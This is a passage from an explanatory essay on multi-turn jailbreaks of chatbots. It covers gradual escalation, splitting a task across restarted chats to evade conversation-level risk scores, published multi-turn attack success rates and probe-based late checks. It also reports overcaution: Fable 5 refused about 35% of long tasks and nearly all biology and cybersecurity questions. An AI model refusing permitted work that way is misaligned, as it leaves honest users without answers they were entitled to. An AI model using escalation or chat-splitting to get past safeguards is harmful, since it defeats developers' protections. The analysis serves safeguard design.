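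Ending a conversation and starting a new one needs no storage, and it removes the influence of the model's earlier answers. If the chatbot in the toy model has k = 0.8 but starts a new conversation after every two requests it grants, the user never obtains anything above severity 5.4. Without these restarts, the user eventually obtains everything on the scale.

Starting a new chat means an honest user has to explain everything again, and the model loses earlier remarks that might have been a warning, such as signs of distress. It also resets any conversation-level risk score to zero. Restarting therefore counters drift but makes a split task harder to notice, unless the company links the chats, which brings back the privacy problem.

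### What developers report about multi-turn tests

Developers publish the results of their safety tests in a system card, a document that accompanies a new model. Recent cards list results for conversations and single requests separately, and one can change without the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, but did about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn tests. A developer that ran only one kind of test could miss a change in the other.

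Anthropic says in the card for Claude Sonnet 5 that it updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with changes in attackers' behaviour. This makes the tests more realistic but makes scores from different years harder to compare. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, "including across longer trajectories".

Cisco, which sells security products, reports single-turn and multi-turn attack success rates for models from several companies. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 2.19% of the time in a single turn and 11.16% over several turns. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 2.74% and 24.68%. As with earlier comparisons of this kind, extra tries could account for much of the gap. Five independent tries at 2.19% would give 10.5%, and ten at 2.74% would give 24.3%. Cisco also found that the multi-turn success rate against Grok 4.1 Fast was 44.83 percentage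 points lower with reasoning switched on, so a single setting can matter more than the choice of model.

### Refusing the first step for fear of the last

Honest users often ask for more detail gradually too, as when a student moves from the basics of a subject to its specifics. A safeguard that treats this pattern as suspicious will block harmless questions from some of them because of what a few others might ask later. Volokh describes the same slippery slope inefficiency in voters who reject a useful measure because it might lead to one they oppose.

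Refusals of harmless requests fall mostly on people who work near the forbidden subject, so a low average refusal rate can hide the problem. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters raised refusals of harmless chemistry questions more noticeably than refusals overall. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it said that it had deliberately made the safeguards cautious and that harmless requests would sometimes trigger them. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, the evaluators behind one test of long tasks reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of them, and the testing company Vals AI reported that it refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. In many of these cases an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over, which is better for the user than a plain refusal but still gives them a weaker answer than they asked for.

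Volokh proposes making the last step harder to reach. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, he argues that a constitutional right to own guns could help to pass modest gun laws. Voters who accept registration but oppose confiscation could support registration if they trusted the courts to prevent confiscation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage* also proposes that courts demand only a weak justification when a law treats similar cases differently, so that legislators could grant one case without having to grant the next. Similarly, the cinema chain's eighty-minute rule means the chatbot doesn't have to justify the exact minute to each visitor.

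A reliable check near the end of the slope is a chatbot's equivalent of the constitutional right. Suppose 10,000 visitors open with a question about the film's themes, 500 of them go on to discuss every suspect, and one of those 500 is an attacker trying to extract the ending. Refusing the opening question stops the attacker and 9,999 honest visitors. Checking only the 500, with the error rates used above, wrongly stops about 5 people, and about 1 flag in 6 is right. Honest visitors who get that far will look more like the attacker than the average visitor does, so the real error rate would probably be higher. Even if the check wrongly stopped 10% of them, it would turn away about 50 honest people, compared with 9,999 when the opening question is refused.

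The way Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe serves the same purpose. Their training data labels a whole exchange as harmful or harmless, but the probe has to give a score at every token. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless text and only one ends badly, ordinary training pushes the score for the shared beginning towards 50%. They therefore weighted the error at each position t by

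wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zᵢ),

where zₜ is the probe's raw score, averaged over 16 tokens, and the sum runs over all positions i. If the score is −4 at a point in the harmless beginning and 3 at a point in the harmful ending, the first point counts e⁻⁷ times as much as the second, or about a thousandth. The probe can then rate the beginning as harmless without a significant penalty, even though the exchange ends badly.

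A late check works less well when the earlier answers are useful on their own. Withholding the last clue about the murderer still leaves the visitor with only two suspects. That hardly matters for a film, but partial instructions for a weapon might be enough for someone who can fill in the rest. For harms that severe, a company has a reason to step in earlier, even though this will turn away more honest users.
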